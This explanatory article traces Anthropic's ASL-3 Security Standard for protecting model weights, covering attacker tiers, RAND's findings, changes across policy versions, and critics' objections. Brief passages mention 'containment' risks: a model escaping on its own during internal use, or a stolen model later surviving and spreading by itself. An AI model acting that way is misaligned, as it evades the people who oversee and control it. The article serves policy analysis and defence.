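# Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard: from the 2023 promise to the 2025 activation

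## What is being protected, and from whom

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, first wrote its ASL-3 Security Standard, a published commitment on how well it must protect its more dangerous models from theft. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by staff who can access the systems handling its models' weights, or by an insider working for a government. On 22 May it announced that the standard was in force, beginning with a new model, Claude Opus 4.

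### Model weights

A language model such as Claude is stored as a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the model predicts text well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit US research organisation RAND, describes the weights as the combined result of everything expensive that goes into a model: the computing power, the training data and the research into using both well.

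Training a leading AI model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models at the time. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), or less than $5 for about 750,000 words. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training) to run the model, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

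Most of what keeps a commercial model from helping with dangerous projects, such as building a biological weapon, runs on the developer's own computers. On Anthropic's servers, separate programs called classifiers check both the customer's question and the model's answer, and can block a dangerous exchange. Slower software searches past conversations for misuse that the classifiers missed, and staff can then retrain the classifiers to catch it. Someone who steals the weights and runs them on other machines gets the model without these protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied the activation, adds that the thief would have persistent access, and nobody could interrupt the long exchanges that the report's weapons scenarios depend on.

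Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard stays with the weights because it is part of them. It offers little protection against a thief, however, because fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new examples, can undo it. Anthropic (2023) judged that this would almost certainly cost less than one percent of what the original training cost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) therefore requires evaluators to assume that somebody may steal the weights, and to measure how dangerous a model is by testing versions that lack its safety training.

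A developer also cannot take back leaked weights. It can repair a faulty classifier within days, but anyone who has a copy of the weights can keep it and pass it on. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, that many staff need to know it, and that much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to read them in full. Focusing on weights still leaves a gap, because a rival who learns enough of the methods and know-how that make AI systems better can train a dangerous model without stealing one.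 *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines this knowledge, which is found in code, documents and people's memories and which a brief conversation can sometimes reveal. Anthropic guards other secrets too, but the ASL-3 Security Standard concerns the weights.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy and its levels

The standard is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the safeguards around a model to what the model can do. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic wrote it with advice from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as large-scale destruction, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic's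 central promise was to pause training or delay a release whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

The security standard is Anthropic's promise about its own conduct, and Anthropic can rewrite it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also receives the company's safety reports. Anthropic commits to publishing each new text before it takes effect and logging what has changed. Outsiders can therefore read the standard's terms and follow changes to them, even where they cannot see the security measures.

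Anthropic loosely based the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories handling dangerous biological materials. The more dangerous the organism, the higher the level and the stricter the precautions. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) work the same way. In version 1.0, ASL-1 covered systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous ability, such as one that gives information about biological weapons but is too unreliable for the information to be useful. Anthropic classified Claude 2, its best model in 2023, as ASL-2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed a low level of ability to act on their own.

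Anthropic acknowledged a weak point in the analogy, which is that the top biosafety levels apply to existing pathogens that scientists have studied, while the higher AI levels apply to systems that nobody has built. The company compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it". It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 at the outset and promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped the general form of that promise and committed to reconsidering its whole list of dangerous capabilities whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

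In 2023, "ASL-3" could mean either a set of precautions or a model dangerous enough to need them. Since version 2.0 (October 2024), it has meant only the precautions. People still say "an ASL-3 model", but under the current definition a model operates under ASL-3.

Each level has a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. The Deployment Standard governs how customers and Anthropic's own staff use a model, and aims to prevent misuse. The Security Standard protects the weights and the systems around them from unauthorised access and theft. Version 1.0 drew a similar line between deployment risks and "containment" risks, which arise from merely possessing a powerful model. Containment risks included someone stealing the model and the model escaping by itself during internal use.

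The ASL-3 Security Standard has to be ready before the ASL-3 Deployment Standard because a thief can take a model's weights before any customer uses the model. Under version 2.2, Anthropic may continue training more capable models once it meets the Security Standard, even if the Deployment Standard is unfinished. A model able to significantly help people with basic scientific training build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons requires both standards. A model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic requires the Security Standard but not the Deployment Standard, along with a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims.

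### The ASL-2 baseline

Anthropic released every model before Claude Opus 4 under ASL-2. The security half of ASL-2 requires a system that can "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", a modest aim qualified by both "likely" and "most". Version 2.2 lists the measures under six headings.

The supply-chain heading calls for regular security reviews of vendors and frequent software updates. Offices need visitor logs, and staff need strong authentication, such as physical security keys, for highly sensitive work. The workforce heading covers regular security training for all employees and an insider risk programme that ties each person's access to their job. Compartmentalisation means dividing systems so that a break-in at one point does not give access to the rest, allowing only approved devices, and keeping copies of the weights on approved, restricted systems. The last two headings, infrastructure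 and operations, cover disk encryption, monitoring software, outside certification, rewards for people who report flaws, and compliance drills.

Any technology company with valuable secrets might adopt most of this list. Only the rule about where copies of the weights may be stored is specific to AI developers. In 2023, Anthropic made a second AI-specific commitment, to watch for distillation, in which an attacker asks a model a large number of questions and trains an imitation on the answers. Anthropic removed that commitment from ASL-2 in version 2.0, reasoning that models at this level had not reached dangerous capabilities, so an imitation would not be dangerous either. That argument depends on Anthropic having judged its models' capabilities correctly.

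### A ladder of attackers

A security standard makes sense only against a stated opponent. A lock that stops a passer-by may not delay a burglar with tools, and neither comparison helps much with a locksmith on the payroll. The people who might want Anthropic's weights form a rough ladder, from the least capable to the most:

- Opportunists look for whatever somebody has left open, such as an exposed password or a server that nobody has updated. They have no special interest in Anthropic and tend to move on when they meet resistance.
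- Criminal groups are organised, and will put time and money into a break-in that promises a return. Terrorist organisations and hacktivists, who break into systems for a political cause, belong at about the same height, though their motives differ.
- Corporate spies work for a competitor. They have chosen their target and know what the weights are worth.
- Insiders are employees and others whom the company has already let in. Some can reach systems that process the weights and most cannot.
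- Untargeted state campaigns use a government's hackers and money but spread the same known techniques across many organisations at once.
- Targeted state operations single out one company. The attackers may assemble a chain of techniques that nobody has seen before, use flaws that the software's own makers do not know about (zero-days), or recruit someone on the inside.

Anthropic puts about ten non-state groups beside the targeted state operations, because they have resources or backing on the scale of a state.

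Attackers' resources vary enormously. RAND mentions a USB cable, on sale for $180, that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. It also cites a statement by the director of the FBI implying that China employs more than 175,000 hackers, and estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. States also reuse the tools they build, and using an existing tool against one more company costs little. The cost of developing an attack from scratch therefore overstates what a state with existing tools would have to spend.

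RAND defines five categories of attacker and, for each, a security level that should withstand it. Its researchers listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and asked experts how feasible each was for each category. Eight were rated probably infeasible for the three weaker categories but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. The experts agreed fairly well about what weak attackers can do but much less about strong ones, partly because so little of what states do becomes public. As a precaution, RAND allowed that its scores might be too low.

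Insiders are hard to place on any such scale. RAND built its scale so that each category of attacker can do everything the weaker ones can, but an insider's advantage is access, which has little to do with skill. An engineer with no talent for hacking may be able to reach files that a capable criminal group never will. A government can also combine an insider's access with its own resources by bribing or blackmailing that engineer, or by getting its own candidate hired. RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant one.

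ASL-2 security is meant to stop the least capable attackers. ASL-3 covers more capable ones, up to and including untargeted state campaigns, but has excluded some insiders since 14 May 2025. Anthropic leaves targeted state operations to ASL-4, and had not yet written that level's security requirements in detail when it activated ASL-3.

When Anthropic drew up the standard's security measures in 2023, it also consulted Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs, who co-wrote the then unpublished RAND report. The report came out in 2024, and from version 2.0 onward Anthropic listed it among the guidance that ASL-3 security should follow "where appropriate".

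### Versions of the policy

Four versions of the policy led up to the activation. Anthropic (2026) lists their dates on its website, and *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) gives the date of the activation announcement. Anthropic has since rewritten the whole policy as version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. By July 2026, the policy had reached version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

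| Date | Step | Effect on the ASL-3 Security Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Version 1.0 | First statement of the standard, with a list of security measures |
| 15 October 2024 | Version 2.0 | Criteria in place of the list; attackers sorted into those in scope and those out of scope |
| 31 March 2025 | Version 2.1 | Changes to the capability thresholds; security wording the same as in 2.0 |
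| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 | Out of scope: insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights, and all state-compromised insiders |
| 22 May 2025 | Activation | Standard in force, with the release of Claude Opus 4 |

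## Writing the first requirement, September 2023

The main text of Version 1.0 sets a target for how hard it should be to steal the weights of ASL-3 models, and an appendix of about a page lists the kinds of security measures Anthropic meant to use. The company expected its ASL-3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might begin to matter within a year or two.

### The target

Anthropic promised to strengthen its security until non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, were "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and advanced attackers, such as states, could not steal them "without significant expense".

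In a footnote, Anthropic defined non-state attackers to include persistent attackers as well as opportunists, and gave hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies as examples. It excluded about ten unnamed non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing. It put off until higher safety levels the question of how to keep its models from making those groups, or states, more destructive.

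The footnote does not mention employees. The appendix contains several measures against insiders, so Anthropic plainly had them in mind, but only later versions address whether an engineer who copies the weights counts as a "non-state attacker".

Anthropic asked for less protection against states because it expected AI to increase the danger from non-state attackers first. It saw a significant risk that someone would use a stolen ASL-3 model as a weapon, and a small risk that later improvements would enable the stolen model to survive and spread on its own. It did not think an ASL-3 model could escape by itself, because such a model would probably fail to get past even simple security measures.

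Some readers thought this too weak. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on the launch announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, objected that anything less than military-grade security made it very likely that at least one state would obtain the models. The target allows for this, because a state could spend enough to steal a model even if Anthropic kept its promise. Anthropic's reasoning is strongest if a state would gain little from the weights and would keep its copy to itself, since a leaked copy could still reach terrorists.

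The target is also hard to measure. Anthropic did not say how much expense is "significant", or whether to count what a state has already spent on tools it can reuse. RAND's example of such a tool runs code on other people's computers through the Chrome browser and might cost $500,000 to buy or develop.

"Unlikely" is just as vague, since Anthropic gave neither a probability nor a time period. RAND's experts scored the feasibility of attacks by estimating the chance that a single operation would succeed, and RAND cautioned that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. Anthropic did not say which of these chances it meant to keep low. In its early sketch of ASL-4, by comparison, theft should be "prohibitively costly" for states even if many employees and the model itself help the thief.

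### The security appendix

The ASL-3 measures come on top of those for ASL-2, and Anthropic grouped them under eight themes.

The first measures concern software. Anthropic would keep a strict inventory of every component it uses to develop and run its models, because it can't repair a flawed component it doesn't know about. It would also follow two public standards for building software safely, the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) and Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). Under the appendix's scheme, a protected build system produces each program, and a cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered it since. The company's systems check the signature before they deploy the program. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), posted two months earlier, describes the result as a chain of custody that lets people trace a model in use back to the company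 that developed it.

Anthropic would favour security-minded hardware manufacturers and suppliers, because a device can arrive with a built-in weakness. It would keep sensitive weights in central, restricted storage, which leaves fewer copies to guard. For physical security, it would search the premises for signs of intrusion and make servers and other devices harder to attack from outside.

The clause most relevant to theft falls under the theme of segmentation, which means dividing up systems to contain a break-in. Staff would work with the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, so a researcher could send a model questions or run an experiment on it without having the file. Anthropic would also restrict outside services' direct access to the weights and tell employees that it monitors how they use the weights.

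Monitoring would include regular searches for intruders already in its systems, the blocking of malicious queries, and a limit on how many times each set of login credentials could run a model. Anthropic did not explain why it chose this measure, but the limit would slow down anyone trying to collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. Under a separate theme, Anthropic would enforce its security rules through code wherever it could, rather than rely on people to remember them.

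The appendix calls for multi-party controls and incentives to report risks as protection against insiders. *Frontier Model Security* describes the kind of control Anthropic had in mind and compares it to a vault that needs two people with two keys. Nobody has standing access to the most important systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets access for a limited time. Under the same theme, the appendix also requires laptops and other staff devices to run only software the company has allowed.

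These rules also help against outsiders, who may break into an employee's computer and act in that person's name. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024), Anthropic ranked the compromise of an insider's device as its highest risk. It gave this as its reason for concentrating on multi-party approval and temporary access, which it later built into its systems.

The last theme is testing and staff. Anthropic wanted a dedicated red team, a group that attacks its own employer's systems to find weaknesses. The team would have continuing access to designs and code, and would also test for insider threats. The plan also included honeypots, which are decoys that honest users have no reason to touch, to expose anyone who opens them. The appendix calls for "substantial capacity" in security but doesn't give a number. By May 2024, around 8 percent of Anthropic's employees worked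 on security or related work.

### Training techniques and hyperparameters

Anthropic also made a promise besides the one about weights, which was to share its training techniques and hyperparameters only with staff who needed to know them. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose for a training run, such as the size of the model and how strongly each example changes it. Someone who knows them and has enough computing power and data can build a similar model with much less trial and error. Anthropic said its aim was to avoid spreading dangerous models and empowering bad actors.

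In September 2023, Anthropic had begun classifying its proprietary data by sensitivity, but described full compartmentalisation of its code as a goal to reach before ASL-3. It specified which attackers its protections for model weights should stop, but set no comparable target for the need-to-know rule.

The rule is also harder to enforce than limits on access to the weights, because researchers need to read the code and discuss the methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways an attacker might get this knowledge, and noted that a glance at a screen can reveal some of it.

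### The deadline and the pause

The policy required Anthropic to have the security measures in place before it trained an ASL-3 model. A model's weights exist from the start of training, and the policy applied to a model that was dangerous at any stage, including before Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful requests.

The deadline had no fixed date because it depended on test results. Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities every three months, and also whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods. Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning, and aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the warning and the level it was concerned about.

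If a model set off the alarm and the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would make sure they were active and carry on training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and study the model. What happened next depended on what it found:

- If the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to ASL-3, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and resume.
- If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place.
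- If the model had already passed ASL-3, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights at once. Senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of information security, would meet to decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Every quarter the Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust on progress and any shortcomings. In an emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially after consulting governments.

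*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared version 1.0 with the British government's guidance for AI companies and recommended that other developers adopt the same pause commitment. A later commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause, and doubted that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

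Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause" if its safety measures fell behind, but it could still avoid a long halt by deciding that a test had been too cautious or by changing the policy. Either way, outsiders would at least have seen a revised policy.

The commitment lasted until February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 on the grounds that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Under version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay development in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model.

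### What an outsider could check

The ASL-3 list begins with what "labs should" do, then commits Anthropic to a set of "security themes". Some clauses describe things that are either present or absent, so an auditor with access to Anthropic's systems could check for them. Others only name an aim, which Anthropic could claim to have met whether it had done a little work or a lot.

| Theme | What an auditor could look for | Wording that only names an aim |
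|---|---|---|
| Software | An inventory of components; signature checks at deployment | "Frequent" updates |
| Hardware and storage | Central, restricted storage for sensitive weights | "Security-minded" manufacturers; "secure design patterns" |
| Premises | Records of searches for intruders | "Hardened" hardware |
| Segmentation | Managed interfaces in place of downloads; notices to staff about monitoring | Segmentation "to a high threshold" |
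| Monitoring | A limit on model runs for each set of credentials | Avoiding interactions that "could bypass monitoring" |
| Enforcement | Nothing specific | Less reliance on "manual compliance" |
| Insiders and devices | Approval by more than one person; devices that run only allowed software | Incentives to report risks |
| Testing and staff | A dedicated red team that tests for insider threats; honeypots | "Diverse" experience; "substantial capacity" |

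Even the clauses in the middle column leave many details unspecified. Anthropic did not say which actions need a second person's approval, or how many model runs the limit allows. It had recommended two-party control in *Frontier Model Security* for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying advanced models, but did not include that scope in the policy. Even if Anthropic implemented every item on the checklist, its weights could still be stolen, so completing the checklist would not prove that it had met its target.

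Members of the public could check almost none of this. Another commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* pointed out that a bug bounty programme, one of the ASL-2 measures, was visible from outside, and that Anthropic did not have one. The ASL-2 list also calls for outside certification and external reviews, which carried over to ASL-3, but the ASL-3 list adds no further audit. Anthropic mentioned external audits of its safety measures only in its sketch of ASL-4. Anderson-Samways and colleagues, who summed up the ASL-3 measures as "intermediate cybersecurity", wanted outside verification to begin at ASL-3, though they meant verification of model test results.

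In May 2024 Anthropic reported that the security targets in its 2023 policy had been especially valuable in helping its security team set priorities. It also conceded that the policy was ambiguous in places, and warned that overly specific requirements were unlikely to last while so many questions remained open. It acted on that view in October 2024 by replacing the listed measures with broader criteria.

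### The list that Anthropic promised

Anthropic called the appendix a preview and promised to add a more comprehensive list of the ASL-3 measures it had implemented once RAND published its report on securing weights. It made the same promise for ASL-2. RAND's newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (30 May 2024) announced the finished report. Anthropic added neither list to version 1.0 before version 2.0 replaced it on 15 October 2024. Version 2.2 lists the ASL-2 measures under the same six headings as in 2023.

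On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 security controls on its website, under 17 headings. This was the closest equivalent to the 2023 ASL-3 list, and it covered most of the same themes in more detail. For example, the honeypots would include fake model weights, and employees would have different levels of clearance for training techniques and hyperparameters. The description did not include the limit on model runs for each set of credentials.

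Anthropic had promised a list of measures it had implemented, but this was a list of plans, which it called "non-binding". It said that many of the controls were already in place but did not say which, and explained that it had kept the description general to avoid helping attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold technical details, but Anthropic could still have marked which of the 17 headings were finished.

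On the same page Anthropic reviewed its own compliance with version 1.0 and reported four lapses, all in its tests of models. In one of them, a round of testing finished three days late. Anthropic did not mention the missing lists. It activated the ASL-3 Security Standard in May 2025, 20 months after making the promise, and described in an accompanying report how it had put the standard into practice.

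## Replacing listed measures with criteria, October 2024

In version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic dropped its list of ASL-3 security measures. Instead, it specified which attackers it had to stop and four criteria for showing that it could. Anthropic could then choose most of the measures itself.

Anthropic had signaled the change in May 2024, when it wrote that it expected to state the goal of defending against non-state attackers without specifying detailed controls in advance. It would pair the goal with an "attestation" process, in which the company would draw up detailed lists of controls, disinterested experts would review them, and the board would give its approval.

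### Attackers in and out of scope

The new target is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing model weights. Anthropic explained "most attackers" by naming the groups that the standard covers:

- hacktivists
- criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- Anthropic's own employees, with an exception in a footnote that the company widened in May 2025
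- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

The October 2024 standard put two kinds of attacker out of scope. One is a state-sponsored programme that specifically targets Anthropic, for example with a new chain of attacks or by compromising an insider. The other is the group of about ten non-state organisations with state-level resources that Anthropic had already excluded in 2023.

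The two descriptions of states overlap. Anthropic equated untargeted techniques with anything other than new attack chains, which suggests that the standard covers every state attack that uses familiar methods. But a state might single out Anthropic and send its staff ordinary phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords. That attack seems to be in scope because its method is familiar, but also out of scope because it specifically targets the company.

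Anthropic said it left out the strongest attackers because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This testing is a second round of capability tests, which Anthropic runs while moving a model to ASL-3 to make sure that the model does not need ASL-4. In October 2024 Anthropic was still working out which capabilities would require ASL-4, so the exclusion depended on a test it had not yet defined. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

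### The four criteria

Anthropic modelled its new way of judging safeguards on safety cases, according to its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in industries such as nuclear power write them for regulators. Anthropic makes its argument about ASL-3 security in an internal document, the Safeguards Report, which must meet criteria on threat modelling, security frameworks, audits and third-party environments.

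Threat modelling means working out who might attack, what they want and how they could get it. Anthropic must link each threat to the assets at risk and the routes an attacker could take, and must have a plan for revising the results over time. Anthropic suggested using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' techniques. An analyst might start with a criminal group that steals login details, trace which staff accounts can reach a server holding model weights, and conclude that those accounts need stronger protection.

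For the risks it finds, Anthropic must follow industry-standard security frameworks and extend them where necessary. It divided this criterion into five headings:

- Perimeters and access controls keep unauthorised people away from models and critical systems. Anthropic expects to use physical security, encryption, cloud security and access management, and to minimise and monitor access to the weights.
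- Lifecycle security protects the software and hardware that go into developing a model, so that nobody can slip in a compromised component. The expected measures include a software inventory, careful hardware purchasing and binary authorisation, which allows only approved programs to run.
- Monitoring covers the search for threats and weaknesses. Anthropic expects to update staff devices, test its products, manage its logs, keep track of its assets and set traps for intruders.
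- Resourcing means investing enough in security. Anthropic expects this to take roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees, including those in related work.
- Existing guidance means following published advice "where appropriate". Besides the RAND report, Anthropic named joint advice from US and allied government agencies on deploying AI systems securely, and several general standards. One was NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and another was SOC 2, a standard that outside auditors use to assess technology companies.

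Under the first three headings, Anthropic must protect, secure or monitor something, but it only "expects" to use the listed measures. It could replace any of them without breaking the policy, as long as it could still show that the weights were well protected.

The audit criterion requires Anthropic to develop plans for auditing the design and implementation of its security programme and reporting the findings to management. The audits should include independent validation of Anthropic's threat model and risk assessment, tests by auditors of whether a sample of its controls works in practice, and periodic attacks on its systems by well-known red-teamers with a record in hacking competitions. These are serious checks, but the criterion requires only plans for them, so read literally, it would allow Anthropic to meet the standard before anyone had carried out an audit.

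Third-party environments are other companies' systems that run Anthropic's models, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex. A partner's safeguards may differ from Anthropic's. In 2023 Anthropic relied on contracts and promised to verify that each one bound the distribution partner to the same or similar safety measures. Version 2.0 adds a requirement to document how every relevant model will meet the other criteria in these environments, and keeps a review of major contracts by the Responsible Scaling Officer.

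### Comparing the two versions

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Non-state attackers are "unlikely to be able to steal" weights | "Highly protected" against most attackers' attempts | Not comparable: neither phrase comes with a probability or a test |
| State attackers | No state can steal weights without significant expense | Protection against untargeted campaigns only | Weaker: more protection against untargeted campaigns, but no promise about targeted ones |
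| Training secrets | Only staff who need to know have access to training techniques and hyperparameters | No equivalent | Weaker: the commitment has gone from the binding text |
| Named controls | Specific measures under eight themes | General duties, with examples of measures | Weaker: Anthropic can replace the examples |
| Audits and testing | Penetration tests and a dedicated red team; no audits beyond those for ASL-2 | Plans for audits, expected to include independent validation, sample checks of controls and tests by independent red-teamers | Stronger: Anthropic must plan to audit its security programme and report the findings to management |
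| Staffing | "Substantial capacity" | Roughly 5–10 percent of employees | Stronger: there is a number to compare with the facts |

The change on state attackers is the most important one for the risk of theft. The 2023 promise was vague about how much expense was "significant", but it applied to every state, so Anthropic had to consider what a targeted operation would cost. Version 2.0 no longer promised any particular result against states, and Anthropic could meet the standard without considering that cost. Its actual security against states may not have weakened, because many measures that stop criminals also make a spy agency's work harder.

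Anthropic also removed the need-to-know rule that had protected training secrets. The changelog, which describes the most notable differences from version 1.0, does not mention this. Anthropic defined its Security Standards as protecting AI models, "particularly their weights and associated systems". That might cover the computers that hold training code, but it does not require the company to limit which researchers may learn a training method.

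The staffing range is the only numerical target in the new security requirement, and Anthropic was already within it when the requirement was published. In May 2024, Anthropic had reported a share of about 8 percent and said it expected that to grow, but the new range would have allowed it to fall.

### Planned safeguards outside the policy

On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic also published a non-binding description of its planned ASL-3 security controls. The policy requires Anthropic to release key information about its safeguards, including its plans, but Anthropic can change those plans without breaking the policy. It expected to post updates at least every six to 12 months.

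Much of the detail from 2023 reappeared in this description. The table shows what happened to seven of the 2023 measures in the two documents of October 2024.

| Measure in 2023 | Binding text of version 2.0 | Non-binding plan |
|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know access to training techniques | Nothing | Clearance levels and separate permissions for each role |
| Approval by more than one person | "Access management" | Multi-party authorisation for temporary access, with a justification and a check by a hardware device |
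| Managed interfaces in place of downloads | "Weight access minimization" | Research tools that give no direct access to weights |
| Searches of the premises | "Physical security" | Regular sweeps for intruders and surveillance devices, and staged break-ins |
| Honeypots | "Intruder deception techniques" | Honeypots, including fake model weights |
| Signed software and the SLSA standard | "Artifact integrity" | SLSA as an example, and records of where software packages come from |
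| Only allowed software on staff devices | "Binary authorization" | Approved software only, on every device, with a strict approval process |

For six of these measures, the policy still has a general phrase that could cover the original measure. An auditor could ask Anthropic how it manages access, for example, but no clause in version 2.0 requires a second person's approval. The need-to-know rule is the clearest case of a measure that moved out of the policy altogether.

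Like the limit on model runs for each set of credentials, a few other clauses from 2023 appear in neither document. One restricted outside services' direct access to the weights, and another required Anthropic to tell employees that it monitors how they use the weights. Anthropic may have kept these measures, but it no longer publicly committed to them.

The plan also contains measures that were not on the 2023 list. Anthropic intended to set up an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes, and to collect its main security logs in one place so that staff and software could search them for signs of an attack. It would define all new production infrastructure in code and have the security team review any changes, so that the team could catch a dangerous setting before it took effect. The plan also calls for regular audits of the company's cloud systems, where a mistake in the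 settings can expose data without any break-in.

### Who decides

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether Anthropic has met the standard. Before the company goes ahead, they share their decision and the feedback they received with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The attestation process Anthropic outlined in May 2024 included board approval, but version 2.0 requires them only to inform the board.

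Review by outside experts also became less certain. Anthropic said it would generally ask internal and external experts for feedback to improve its future methods, and would "likely" ask them before deciding high-stakes questions. It also committed to a third-party check, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. That review covers whether Anthropic wrote the required report and sent it to the right people, not whether the security is adequate.

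If Anthropic cannot show that it meets the standard, it must restrict deployment and further training. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that are quicker or simpler but give the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on a single-purpose, isolated network. If no interim measure is good enough, which Anthropic considered unlikely, it must delete the weights.

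A footnote allows Anthropic to lower the requirements themselves if another developer reaches a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards and so creates a serious risk for the world, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in urging the US government to act. The equivalent clause in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency.

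Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a LessWrong post, called the idea behind the footnote fine but asked for a blunter acknowledgement, such as an estimate of how many deaths per year to expect from Anthropic's own work. When Anthropic moved further from fixed commitments in 2026, Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) cited this kind of language as evidence that the policy had never been as binding as many people believed.

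### The dispute over vagueness

Anthropic rewrote the requirements because it wanted them to be "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more about the risks. It also said its first year under the policy had taught it to build in more flexibility. The lapses that led to that lesson were all in its tests of models, so they are not evidence that the list of security measures had caused problems.

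Using criteria still makes sense for security, because attackers change their methods and a company that has promised a particular control must keep paying for it even after finding a better one. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer point to a missing control as a broken promise. A missing honeypot would have clearly breached the 2023 list. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could reply that other measures made the honeypot unnecessary, and its evidence would be in an internal report.

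Stein-Perlman made this criticism on the day of the release, calling the new deployment safeguards "more meta" because Anthropic now promised to make a case for its safeguards instead of promising particular ones. Stein-Perlman accepted that choosing exact safeguards in advance is hard, but argued that the policy would fail the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts that AI poses catastrophic risks. A policy passes the test if it would still keep the public safe with someone who shares LeCun's views in charge of carrying it out. Under Anthropic's policy, such a person could easily write a report concluding that the safeguards were good enough.

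In a comment below the post, Stein-Perlman extended the criticism to the new ASL-3 Security Standard, calling it too vague to feel good about. Stein-Perlman saw it as closer to a discussion of security themes than to a commitment to do particular things when a model became dangerous.

Another commenter agreed that Anthropic had abandoned various specifics, but replied that the new standard was much more specific about which attackers it had to stop, how to model threats and how to validate the result. The commenter thought these were the most important parts of the standard. For instance, version 1.0 referred to non-state attackers, while version 2.0 lists the groups it covers. The commenter still expected the policy to fail the LeCun test because its guidance on auditing was too imprecise.

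Stein-Perlman then wrote "I changed my mind" in a note added to the original comment. Stein-Perlman argued that it was better to commit to a process than to specific safeguards, because nobody yet knew which safeguards would matter most and committing to specific ones would waste resources. Stein-Perlman added that a strong commitment of this kind requires external auditing, and also praised Anthropic for publishing its non-binding plans.

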